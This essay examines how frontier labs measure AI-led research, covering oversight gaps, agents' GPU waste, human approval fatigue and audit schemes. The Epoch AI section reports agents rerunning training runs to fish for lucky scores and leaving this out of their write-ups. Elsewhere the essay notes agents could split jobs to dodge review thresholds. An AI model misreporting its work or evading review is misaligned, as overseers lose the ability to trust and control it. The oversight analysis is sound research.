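In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions, and how the company allocates computing. By the first measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is very close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale.

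The index weights each task by the time it would take a human, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude produced. This weighting can greatly understate the human role in decisions about computing. Suppose Claude repairs a training pipeline, which would have taken an engineer six hours, and the engineer then takes five minutes to decide on a run of 10,000 GPU-hours. Measured by working time, Claude led almost 99% of the work, even though the engineer made the only decision about the GPU-hours.

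Much of the work Claude leads may also be engineering rather than research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. The Decoder reports that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code and that human code review has become the bottleneck there. Claude can evidently write most of the code while leading only a quarter of the work.

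Staff surveys are harder to rely on. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used one in its argument about the risks of automated R&D. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people answering such surveys are often badly calibrated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report depends substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

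Even a perfect survey of productivity would not show how much faster the research goes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's interpretation of its fourfold productivity figure for its Mythos model. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than it had observed, or around 40-fold. The post argues that about fivefold would be enough, if that means staff do the same work five times faster.

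Scarce computing is one reason the true number might be high. If experiments are already waiting for GPUs, researchers who work four times as fast will mostly lengthen the queue, though they can partly offset this by choosing better experiments.

Comparable figures on agents' research at Google DeepMind and Meta don't seem to be public. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite a statement by Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Like Anthropic's 90%, that figure covers only code and doesn't show who chose the experiments that the code ran.

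### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for this kind of automation. They define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to get the desired outputs. The oversight gap is then:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They also distinguish the oversight a team achieves from the oversight it has the capacity for. If a team's agents run 700 experiments a week and each needs five minutes of a person's attention, the team needs about 58 hours of oversight a week. If it has 20 hours available but uses only eight, the gap is about 50 hours. Using all 20 would still leave a gap of about 38 hours.

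Automation can widen or narrow the oversight gap. Agents produce more experiments for people to check, and researchers who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A lab might also employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work. But agents keep extensive logs, a lab can monitor them continuously in a way that employees wouldn't accept, and AI tools can help with the review. Agents also free researchers' time, though Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may spend it on making models more capable.

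People can have oversight in this sense even if agents choose every experiment. A manager who understands the process and catches bad results before they reach the final model has a good deal of it. Whether people could have chosen other experiments is a separate question, which three of the metrics come closest to measuring. How researchers use their time also matters, because oversight takes staff time.

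| Metric | What it would record | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How AI takes part in setting research agendas, starting training runs and deploying models | OpenAI's share of agent tokens that go to planning |
| Compute distribution | How much computing goes to each R&D activity | Anthropic's measure of compute allocation |
| AI permission lists | What agents may do without human approval, and what needs it | METR's early-2026 findings on agents' permissions at four companies |
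| Researchers' time | How many hours go to oversight and other work | A section of OpenAI's November report |

Chan and colleagues propose a survey each time a lab makes a high-stakes decision. This would reveal much more than token counts, because it could record whether an agent suggested the chosen option or wrote the only summary the decision-maker read. The survey depends on honest answers and on someone deciding in advance which decisions are high-stakes. A lab that surveyed only its biggest training runs would miss the thousands of small experiments that determine which ideas get a big run.

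How a lab distributes its computing is easier to measure than how much of its research agents carry out. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift computing towards internal inference, so a rising inference share would be a sign of automation. But a breakdown of GPU-hours by activity doesn't show whether people or agents submitted the jobs. A lab could report that 30% of its computing went to RL experiments without knowing who launched them.

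Permission lists would help fill that gap. A lab might let agents submit any job that fits on one server but require a person's approval for anything larger. If its mix of jobs matched that of Meta's clusters, agents could submit nine in ten jobs without approval while controlling less than a tenth of the computing. That limit on computing holds only if the scheduler enforces the rule and agents can't split large jobs into small ones.

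Chan and colleagues recommend reading such metrics together. For example, they say it could be a serious concern if AI takes a growing part in a lab's high-stakes decisions while defects in the research output also increase. They think the most feasible ways for companies to start tracking oversight are permission lists, decision surveys and records of researchers' time.

### Who can check the figures

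A company can choose which of these figures to publish, so outsiders' access matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) reported on an investigation for which Anthropic gave METR a high level of access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

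METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

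METR estimated that Anthropic was improving on well-defined benchmark tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no control group, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because readers can't see that evidence, they have to rely more on METR's judgement.

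Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as Anthropic's three metrics. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so they could ask directly for the agents' share of GPU-hours. Publishing that single percentage would probably reveal little to competitors, but a breakdown by research area might show them the company's research priorities.

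Computing is easier to verify than the other measures here. Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An evaluator who knows that a cluster has 10,000 GPUs can work out that it supplies 21.6 million GPU-hours in 90 days, and every reported use, plus idle time, has to add up to that total. This check wouldn't catch a company that counted agents' jobs as people's, because the total would still be right. To detect that, an evaluator would need job records that identify the agents.

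The labs have also begun to publish figures on the models themselves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, and OpenAI had already published its own. Loss measures how well a raw model compresses text, and OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs use it to limit how far they go before their safety work catches up. Such a limit would apply whether people or agents ran the experiments, so it could slow a lab down without giving its staff any more say over what the agents try.

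None of this disclosure appears to be compulsory. OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself, and that it would continue to be transparent even without such a requirement. OpenAI does business in California, New York and the European Union, so its wording implies that none of their rules required public tracking at the time. This is indirect evidence about the law, and regulators may still be able to request some of the figures in confidence.

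Chan and colleagues favour confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. They name compute distribution and AI use in high-stakes decisions among the most promising candidates. Industry totals would protect each company's secrets, but if agents launched most of the experiments at one lab while people still launched most of them at the others, the totals would hide that difference.

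## How well agents choose and run experiments

The labs report how long agents work and how many tasks they finish. A team that gives an agent a GPU budget also needs to know how well the agent uses it, which depends on whether the agent can choose informative experiments and run them without wasting GPU time.

An agent can be good at choosing experiments but bad at running them, or the reverse. Suppose an agent uses 800 GPU-hours on forty overnight jobs, each testing a sensible idea, and thirty of the ideas have clearly failed within the first ten minutes. If the agent lets those thirty jobs run to the end, it wastes about 560 GPU-hours even though it chose its experiments well.

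### Busy GPUs and wasted work

Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, measured this kind of waste in *ComputeWise* (2026). They built a simulated GPU because such tests are expensive on real machines, where one run can hold four GPUs for most of a day. The agent writes and launches ordinary scripts. Where a script would use the GPU, the simulator waits as long as an earlier, real run took and then returns the numbers from that run. The right answer to each task is known in advance, so agents that get it right differ only in how long they take.

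In one of the nine tasks, the agent has four GPUs and must decide which of nine new optimisers to adopt for training a language model. An optimiser passes if training takes at most 25% longer than with the current one and the loss at step 1,000 is at least 0.005 lower. The agent can launch 50 training runs of one to two and a half hours each, five for every candidate and five for the current optimiser.

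Within half an hour, it is clear that eight of the nine candidates can't pass. A careful engineer would stop them there and finish only the ten runs that still matter, which takes 15.4 GPU-hours, or 4.0 hours on four GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all fifty runs and gave the right answer after 19.0 hours. Its tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520.

Teams usually measure how well they use their GPUs by utilisation, the share of time the GPUs are busy. Utilisation in this run was excellent, at 93%. But Opus held 4 GPUs for 19.0 hours, or 76 GPU-hours, and getting the answer required 15.4 GPU-hours, about 20% of the total. Utilisation was still high because it includes time spent on runs that weren't needed for the answer.

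Opus's approach was partly justified, because the task's files ask for five runs of each optimiser and the extra results might be useful for another purpose. But Pakhomov and colleagues calculate that an agent could start all five runs of every candidate, stop each run once its log was enough to decide the result, and still finish in 6.5 hours. The comparison with the four-hour schedule is also unfair to Opus, because the schedule relies on knowing in advance which candidate would pass. Without that knowledge, the schedule would have taken slightly longer, and Opus would have needed about 4.4 times as long as the schedule instead of 4.8.

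Across all nine tasks, eight models used 52% of their GPU time for work that was necessary to reach the answer and 22% for unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the other 26%. About a quarter of the runs that reached a supported answer took at least twice as long as a careful schedule.

The idle time often came from starting a long job late. One task asks for a table of forty evaluations that take 36.1 GPU-hours in total, including one that takes 8.1 hours. Four GPUs can finish everything in just over nine hours if the longest evaluation starts immediately, but the instructions list it 36th. An agent that starts it after four hours can't finish before hour 12, and the other three GPUs sit idle for the last four hours. No file gave the running times, but a short trial of each evaluation would have shown which was longest.

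Pakhomov and colleagues picked tasks that produced waste, so these percentages don't estimate how much agents waste in general. They started with 28 realistic designs and dropped 12 because agents lost too little time on them. This suggests that agents handled a good part of ordinary work fairly efficiently, at least in the few trials used to decide which designs to drop. The study also didn't run any agents on physical GPUs.

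### Why a reminder or a scheduler didn't remove it

Reminding an agent to keep its GPUs busy, or giving it a scheduler that starts the next job automatically, works well on a plain list of jobs. Given fourteen jobs of different lengths, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule without either aid. It took 1.02 times as long with the reminder and 1.08 times as long with the scheduler.

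On the nine research tasks they barely helped. The table shows how two Claude models' GPU time divided up, with needed work as whatever the other columns leave:

| Condition | Needed work | Unneeded work | Idle, with a job ready | Idle, with nothing ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50.4% | 21.3% | 5.9% | 22.4% |
| Reminder | 50.9% | 26.3% | 0.5% | 22.3% |
| Scheduler | 51.3% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 21.5% |

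Each remedy filled GPUs that had sat idle while a job was ready, but agents mostly used the time to run more unneeded jobs. The reminder encouraged this with its instruction to keep every GPU busy "until all the runs are finished". On the optimiser task, agents launched fewer than all 50 jobs in three of the six runs without a remedy, but launched 49 or 50 in all twelve runs with the reminder or the scheduler.

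Selection explains some of the failure, since a task stayed in the benchmark only if neither remedy eliminated its waste. But this condition removed only two designs, so it probably isn't the main reason. A scheduler starts the jobs it receives and can't detect that a result from twenty minutes ago has made one of them pointless.

The remedy that worked was to make the agent say what each job is for before running it. In Pakhomov and colleagues' harness, the software around the model, the agent first writes a plan that lists the jobs. For each candidate, the plan labels as a "check" the result that could rule it out with the least computing. Jobs that matter only if a candidate passes its checks wait until those checks finish. An ordinary program then starts the jobs in a good order, stops those that are no longer needed, and prompts the agent when a result needs judging.

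In one task, the agent had to find which methods of compressing a language model's short-term memory kept its scores within two points of the uncompressed model's. Sonnet 5.5 chose two short tests as the checks for each method. Half an hour in, one method scored 59.96, more than two points below the original's 62.42. An agent rejected the method seven seconds later, and the harness stopped one running evaluation and dropped two from the queue, including the one that takes 8.1 hours. The run took 4.5 hours. Without the harness, the same model had launched all forty evaluations and taken 9.7 hours.

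Across five models, the harness removed 82% of the time spent beyond a careful schedule. It did better with the three Claude models (about 90%) than with GPT-6 Astra (63%) or GPT-6.1 Sol (48%). Pakhomov and colleagues had tuned it on the same nine tasks, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

The harness also couldn't make up for poor judgement in the plan. In one task, the agent compares three optimisers and must decide how many of 49 training runs are enough. A careful plan includes a check of the results partway through and stops after 24 runs. In 17 of 48 attempts with the harness, the plan had no such check and the agent did all 49 runs. Every job in these tasks was also known in advance. Nobody has tested the harness on experiments that an agent invents as it goes, which is how most of the systems described earlier work.

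### People waste GPU time too

This doesn't show that agents waste more computing than people do, because Pakhomov and colleagues compared them with a careful schedule, not with human researchers. A researcher with four GPUs might also start all fifty runs and leave them going over the weekend.

The best evidence on how well people choose and run experiments predates research agents. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, studied 96,260 jobs on a Microsoft cluster in late 2017. Jobs that finished successfully used only 44.5% of GPU time, while jobs that users stopped used 37.7% and jobs that failed used 17.8%.

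Even successful jobs often ran for too long. Among the roughly 2,500 jobs whose logs recorded the loss during training, the successful ones spent an average of 62% of their GPU time after coming within 0.1% of their lowest loss. Users typically set the number of passes through the data in advance and let the job run, much the same mistake that Opus made with the optimisers.

But some of this time was well used. Users on SAKURAONE saved GPU-hours by stopping hopeless jobs. A 0.1% difference in loss can also matter. The target in the speedrun contest is a loss of 3.28, so 0.1% is about 0.003, and Prime Intellect's later benchmark accepts a record on a margin of less than half that. Whether the last 0.1% is waste depends on the purpose of the run.

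Jeon and colleagues also found that the GPUs in use at Microsoft were computing only about 52% of the time. This matches ComputeWise's 52% only by coincidence, because Microsoft's figure measures utilisation. The optimiser run would have scored 93% on a similar measure.

Jeon and colleagues recommended running each new job briefly on a single GPU first, which takes little computing, because many failures came from simple programming errors. Agents may already do this more than people do, judging by the many one-minute jobs agents ran on the Harvard cluster.

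### Choosing experiments when there is a clear score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, implements it and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 GPU-hours on a single H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

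The eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can train on them. They recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each expert was paid to review the relevant literature, then worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

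The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours ÷ model's GPU-hours

A model's multiplier is 2 if it needs 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that takes the expert 40. Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results vary greatly between tasks.

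Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So newer models mostly reach a given score with less computing, and the score they reach by the end of the budget is changing less. A lab could use the gain to give each project fewer GPU-hours, or it could keep the same budgets and run more projects, which would leave the queue as long as before.

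The tasks suit agents because every experiment gets a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts hadn't tried the harder version, so they might have done worse on it too.

The experts were better at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom cancelled one partway, except for bugs. The same habit used up many of the GPU-hours in ComputeWise.

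Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) suggests that an agent's skill at this work depends largely on how well it handles noise. After its two-agent experiment in the spring, the company ran the nanoGPT speedrun 153 times with 18 models, using eight GPUs per run and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps and knew only that a better one existed. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record of 2,600. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

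Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but they differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one unlucky run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds and retried failed ideas once the recipe had changed. One late retest by Fable 5 was worth 31 steps. A job that looks redundant can therefore be a good use of GPU time, and someone looking at a list of jobs would struggle to tell it from waste.

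The ranking is less exact than it looks. After a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, while Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35. Fable 5's best run then continued for almost three times as long.

Using a weak model to train a stronger one is another problem with a clear score, and Anthropic has had similar success with agents there. It ran nine in parallel, each with its own starting direction, and they outperformed human researchers.

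### Inventing a method and judging what matters

None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with access to the literature classify 540 of the final submissions in TasteVal, and it found no new component in any of them. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for anyone to invent a method, or the tasks may not need one.

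*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on an Epoch AI test that gave agents more computing and directly asked them for an invention. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new way of training a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary RL uses only the score for each attempt, while the human method also uses text that explains why an attempt failed, such as an error message.

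Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15%, and Owen and Bye think Sol achieved this by copying earlier methods.

Both agents also repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The reruns used GPU-hours but produced no new knowledge, and a person then had to find out which improvements were real.

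Fable 5 thus did best on Prime Intellect's speedrun but failed Epoch AI's test of invention. The difference seems to depend on whether known ideas are enough. Prime Intellect deliberately chose a starting recipe far behind the record, and an agent could close most of the gap by finding and combining methods similar to published ones. Epoch AI started from a strong baseline and measured the agents against an idea that wasn't in their training data. Both tests had a clear score, so that can't explain the difference.

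That comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because the human method worked well enough to publish and the comparison leaves out research teams that spent 3,000 GPU-hours and found nothing. However, newer models had evidently memorised parts of the paper and still didn't match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several negative experiments. So the agents had trouble both thinking of an unfamiliar idea and carrying one out.

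Other research has no score, and someone has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens and a separate GPU budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission.

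The human reviewers rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including repairing rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and the reviewers thought their first hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents then tested their ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and moved on to something less ambitious. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI review tools had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

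Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the scores weren't close, and other experts can check one of the two verdicts because Kirgis and colleagues published the agent's paper and logs for that project.

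The agents in ComputeWise ran too many experiments, and those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran too few. Both groups misjudged how much evidence the question needed. A written plan that says when to stop, applied by a program, fixes most of this problem. Without a stopping rule, a person probably still has to say what result would be convincing.

The age of the models may explain part of the difference between these test results. Opus 4.8 scored a multiplier of only 0.84 in TasteVal, and researchers at OpenAI have since credited agents with helping to produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's agents, however, worked with people who could discard bad ideas, which neither Epoch AI nor Kirgis and colleagues allowed in their tests.

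The evidence favours giving agents a GPU budget to tune a training recipe, where each run takes minutes and has a score that is hard to cheat. The evidence is much weaker for giving them a large budget to "find something new", and a team that does so should expect to spend some of its time checking the results.

### Who pays for an unneeded job

How much an agent's idle GPUs affect other teams depends on how the agent gets them. In ComputeWise, the agent holds four GPUs until it answers, so other teams can't use them even when they're idle. If the agent instead submits each job separately to a shared cluster, any GPU it isn't using goes back to the scheduler. Starting the 8.1-hour evaluation late would still delay the agent's answer, but other teams could use the three idle GPUs.

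A shared queue doesn't recover GPU time spent on unneeded work. In the optimiser example, the GPUs were busy for about 71 GPU-hours, but only 15.4 were needed to answer the question. The agent's jobs would use the remaining 55 even on a well-run cluster. If the cluster is full, a team waiting for those four GPUs waits up to 15 hours longer. A quota limits the loss, and fair-share lowers the priority of the agent's team afterwards, but neither undoes the delay.

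Judging teams by GPU utilisation could make this worse. If a manager takes GPUs away from teams that leave them idle, every team has a reason to have its agent run every experiment on its list, and a team that stops hopeless runs early appears to need fewer GPUs.

Running agents' jobs on spare capacity avoids most of this harm, but only if the scheduler stops them as soon as someone else needs the machines. Small jobs can hold up a large one even when plenty of GPUs are free. If a hundred eight-GPU servers each run one single-GPU job, 700 GPUs are idle, but no job that needs a whole server can start. Microsoft's scheduler was designed to pack small jobs together to prevent this, but when two-thirds of its GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5% of the servers were completely empty. Among jobs that needed more than one GPU, Jeon and colleagues traced about 80% of the waiting time to this fragmentation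 and the rest to teams that had used up their quotas.

In 85% of the cases that involved jobs of five GPUs or more, starting a small job ahead of a large one used idle GPUs without delaying the large job. But Microsoft's scheduler began preempting jobs only when 90% of all GPUs were in use, so below that level a large job could wait behind small ones that nobody needed. A lab that lets agents fill its spare capacity would do better to allow preemption whenever a large job is waiting, however full the cluster is.

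## What human approval can cover as submissions multiply

Because agents are uneven at choosing experiments, a lab might want a person to approve each one before it runs. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each proposal can read 24 in an eight-hour day. That covers 80% of the proposals if her team submits 30 a day, but only 10% if agents raise the number to 240.

The team could assign nine more reviewers, but they would probably be the same researchers whose time the agents were meant to save. The current reviewer could instead give each of the 240 proposals two minutes, which is enough to see how many GPUs a job requests but rarely enough to judge whether the experiment can answer its question. The estimate of 20 minutes per proposal is an assumption, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of agents that one expert can oversee without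 too much fatigue or error as an open question.

### Formal and real authority

A reviewer who reads 10% of the proposals still has the right to refuse any of them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls this right to decide formal authority and distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and can belong to someone else.

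In their model, a manager relies on a subordinate to find a project. Some of the possible projects would do real damage, so a person who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one at random. What happens depends on who learns what the projects are worth:

- With probability E, the manager learns this and chooses the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends.
- If she doesn't but the subordinate does, which has probability e, he recommends his own favourite. She accepts it, because any other choice would be a guess.
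- If neither of them learns anything, no project goes ahead.

The subordinate therefore decides in (1 − E)e of cases. Suppose the subordinate is an AI agent with e = 0.9. When the manager is informed about 80% of proposals, the agent decides 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of them. When she is informed about 10%, the agent decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of them, although she signs off on every project in both cases.

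Whether this hurts her depends on how often the agent wants what she wants. Leaving out the cost of her own time, her expected payoff is:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Here B is the value of her preferred project and α is the chance that the agent's choice suits her. With e = 0.9, the payoffs are:

| | Informed about 80% | Informed about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 0.96B | 0.83B |
| α = 0.3 | 0.85B | 0.34B |

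A reviewer who loses most of her oversight loses 14% of the value of each proposal if the agent's choices usually suit her, and 60% if they usually don't. The tests of research agents suggest that α is fairly high for tuning a training recipe against a clear score and much lower for open-ended questions, so the same reviewer could safely skim proposals from a team tuning recipes but not from a team working on open-ended questions.

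These values are per proposal, and there are now eight times as many proposals. Even with α = 0.3, the daily total rises from about 26B to 82B if the lab has enough GPUs to run everything, which helps explain why a lab might accept the loss of control. But when the cluster is full, a poor experiment takes the place of a better one.

Some of the model's assumptions fit AI agents badly. In the model, a subordinate puts more effort into finding projects when his manager is less likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run organisation keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, because a manager with too many subordinates can't interfere much with any of them. There is little reason to think an AI agent searches less hard because a person might reject its idea. A lab that overloads its reviewers gets more experiments, but probably not more effort from its agents.

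The model also assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. Research agents often submit something anyway. In AlphaLab, for example, a small model ran 33 experiments with meaningless scores. If the agent always submits, it decides 90% of cases rather than 81%, and some of those decisions are guesses. Finally, the manager in the model can investigate any project herself, while a research manager may learn of an option only if an agent mentions it.

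Aghion and Tirole show that a manager is more likely to approve a proposal without checking it when the decision is urgent. If eight GPUs come free at three in the morning and the reviewer arrives at nine, waiting for her wastes 48 GPU-hours. A team that wants its agents to use those idle hours has to approve their jobs in advance or let the jobs run without approval.

### How often people refuse

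The best figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

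Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

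Anthropic published this to support replacing approval requests with an automatic check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and a researcher might be more careful with her own team's GPUs. But neither point easily explains the decline within a session, and a reviewer with 240 proposals would have reviewed more than 50 before lunch.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame such "approval fatigue" on agents that repeatedly ask for permission, and note that the details a reviewer needs are dense, lengthy and scattered. The request may also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports about agents and files, and finds uninformative approval requests in 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but accepting it authorises whatever code is in the script. A command to submit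 a Slurm job likewise gives the name of a script and perhaps a number of GPUs, but not the hypothesis or what the agent will do with the result.

A lab may not notice when review has stopped working, because the approval log would still show a person's name beside every job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure.

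### Approving large jobs or whole plans

The simplest way to save a reviewer's attention is to require approval only for jobs above a certain size. At Meta, under a tenth of jobs needed more than one server. If the 240 daily proposals had the same mix and only jobs that size needed approval, a reviewer would have at most 24 to read each day, which is as many as one person can handle. Those jobs would use over 90% of the GPU time.

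Good managers also behave this way in Aghion and Tirole's account. A manager can build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she gives up the smaller decisions on purpose.

A job's size is only a rough guide to its importance, though. Each of the forty overnight jobs used one server, so none would have reached the reviewer, although together they used 800 GPU-hours. A lab can fix this by adding up the GPU-hours of a whole campaign, which also prevents an agent from avoiding review by splitting a large job into small ones. It is harder to set a threshold that catches a small experiment with serious consequences. A faulty evaluation that takes ten GPU-hours can lead a team to use 10,000 on the wrong model.

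A person who approves a research plan also approves the small jobs within it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably requests for small changes, and people who ask for a plan may be more careful. Even so, the difference suggests that people engage much more with a plan than with a command.

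Approving plans instead of single jobs also gives the reviewer more time for each decision. If each plan covers forty jobs, 240 submissions come from six plans, and she could spend an hour on each plan and still have two hours left. She could use that hour to think of experiments the agent had left out, but she would need a way to add them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a person either confirm a proposed action or take back control and change it. A research reviewer needs the second option, because if she can only approve or reject, she has to accept the agent's plan as written or go without one.

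A useful plan would state the question, the kinds of change the agent may try, the budget, and the results that should make the agent stop or come back for advice. Software can enforce the budget but can't easily check whether later jobs still relate to the question. An agent may also abandon its plan early, as one did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

This problem has no complete solution, because the best later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. An agent that follows a plan listing every job in advance is running little more than a sweep, but if the plan lets the agent respond to what it finds, the reviewer is approving experiments that nobody has thought of yet. A team could require new approval at set points, such as every 200 GPU-hours. The forty overnight jobs would then have stopped for approval after ten, and the team would have had to wake someone up or leave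 the GPUs to other teams.

### Random audits

A reviewer can also let everything run and examine a random sample afterwards. If a fraction f of jobs has a serious flaw and she examines n of them, the chance that she finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of jobs are flawed and she audits 24 a day, she is almost certain to find a flawed one on the first day. If only 1% are flawed, her chance is 21% a day and 70% over a five-day week. Random audits can therefore detect widespread problems but are poor at finding a single bad experiment, which will already have used its GPU-hours by the time it is audited.

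*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing the people instead of the jobs. An independent auditor picks a "contribution", such as a completed set of experiments or a change to a training recipe, which might have involved hundreds of agent runs. The people responsible then have to explain it in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, without AI help and with too little notice to study. They have to explain what they did, why they changed course and how they reached their conclusions, but not why a neural network behaves as it does, which nobody fully understands. If they can't, work on the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it stop until they can.

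If a quarter of a lab's contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. No lab has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours of staff time.

They also found signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024. On code with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. Yet about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use still received a formal human review, the same share as before, so tracking only that share would not have revealed the decline. Comments per line are an imperfect measure, since longer changes may contain more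 routine code, and open-source projects differ from AI companies. But the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, has described something similar at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

A comprehension audit would test whether people's choices were informed, which no approval log can do. But it wouldn't test whether people made the choices themselves, because a team could perfectly explain forty experiments that its agent had chosen.

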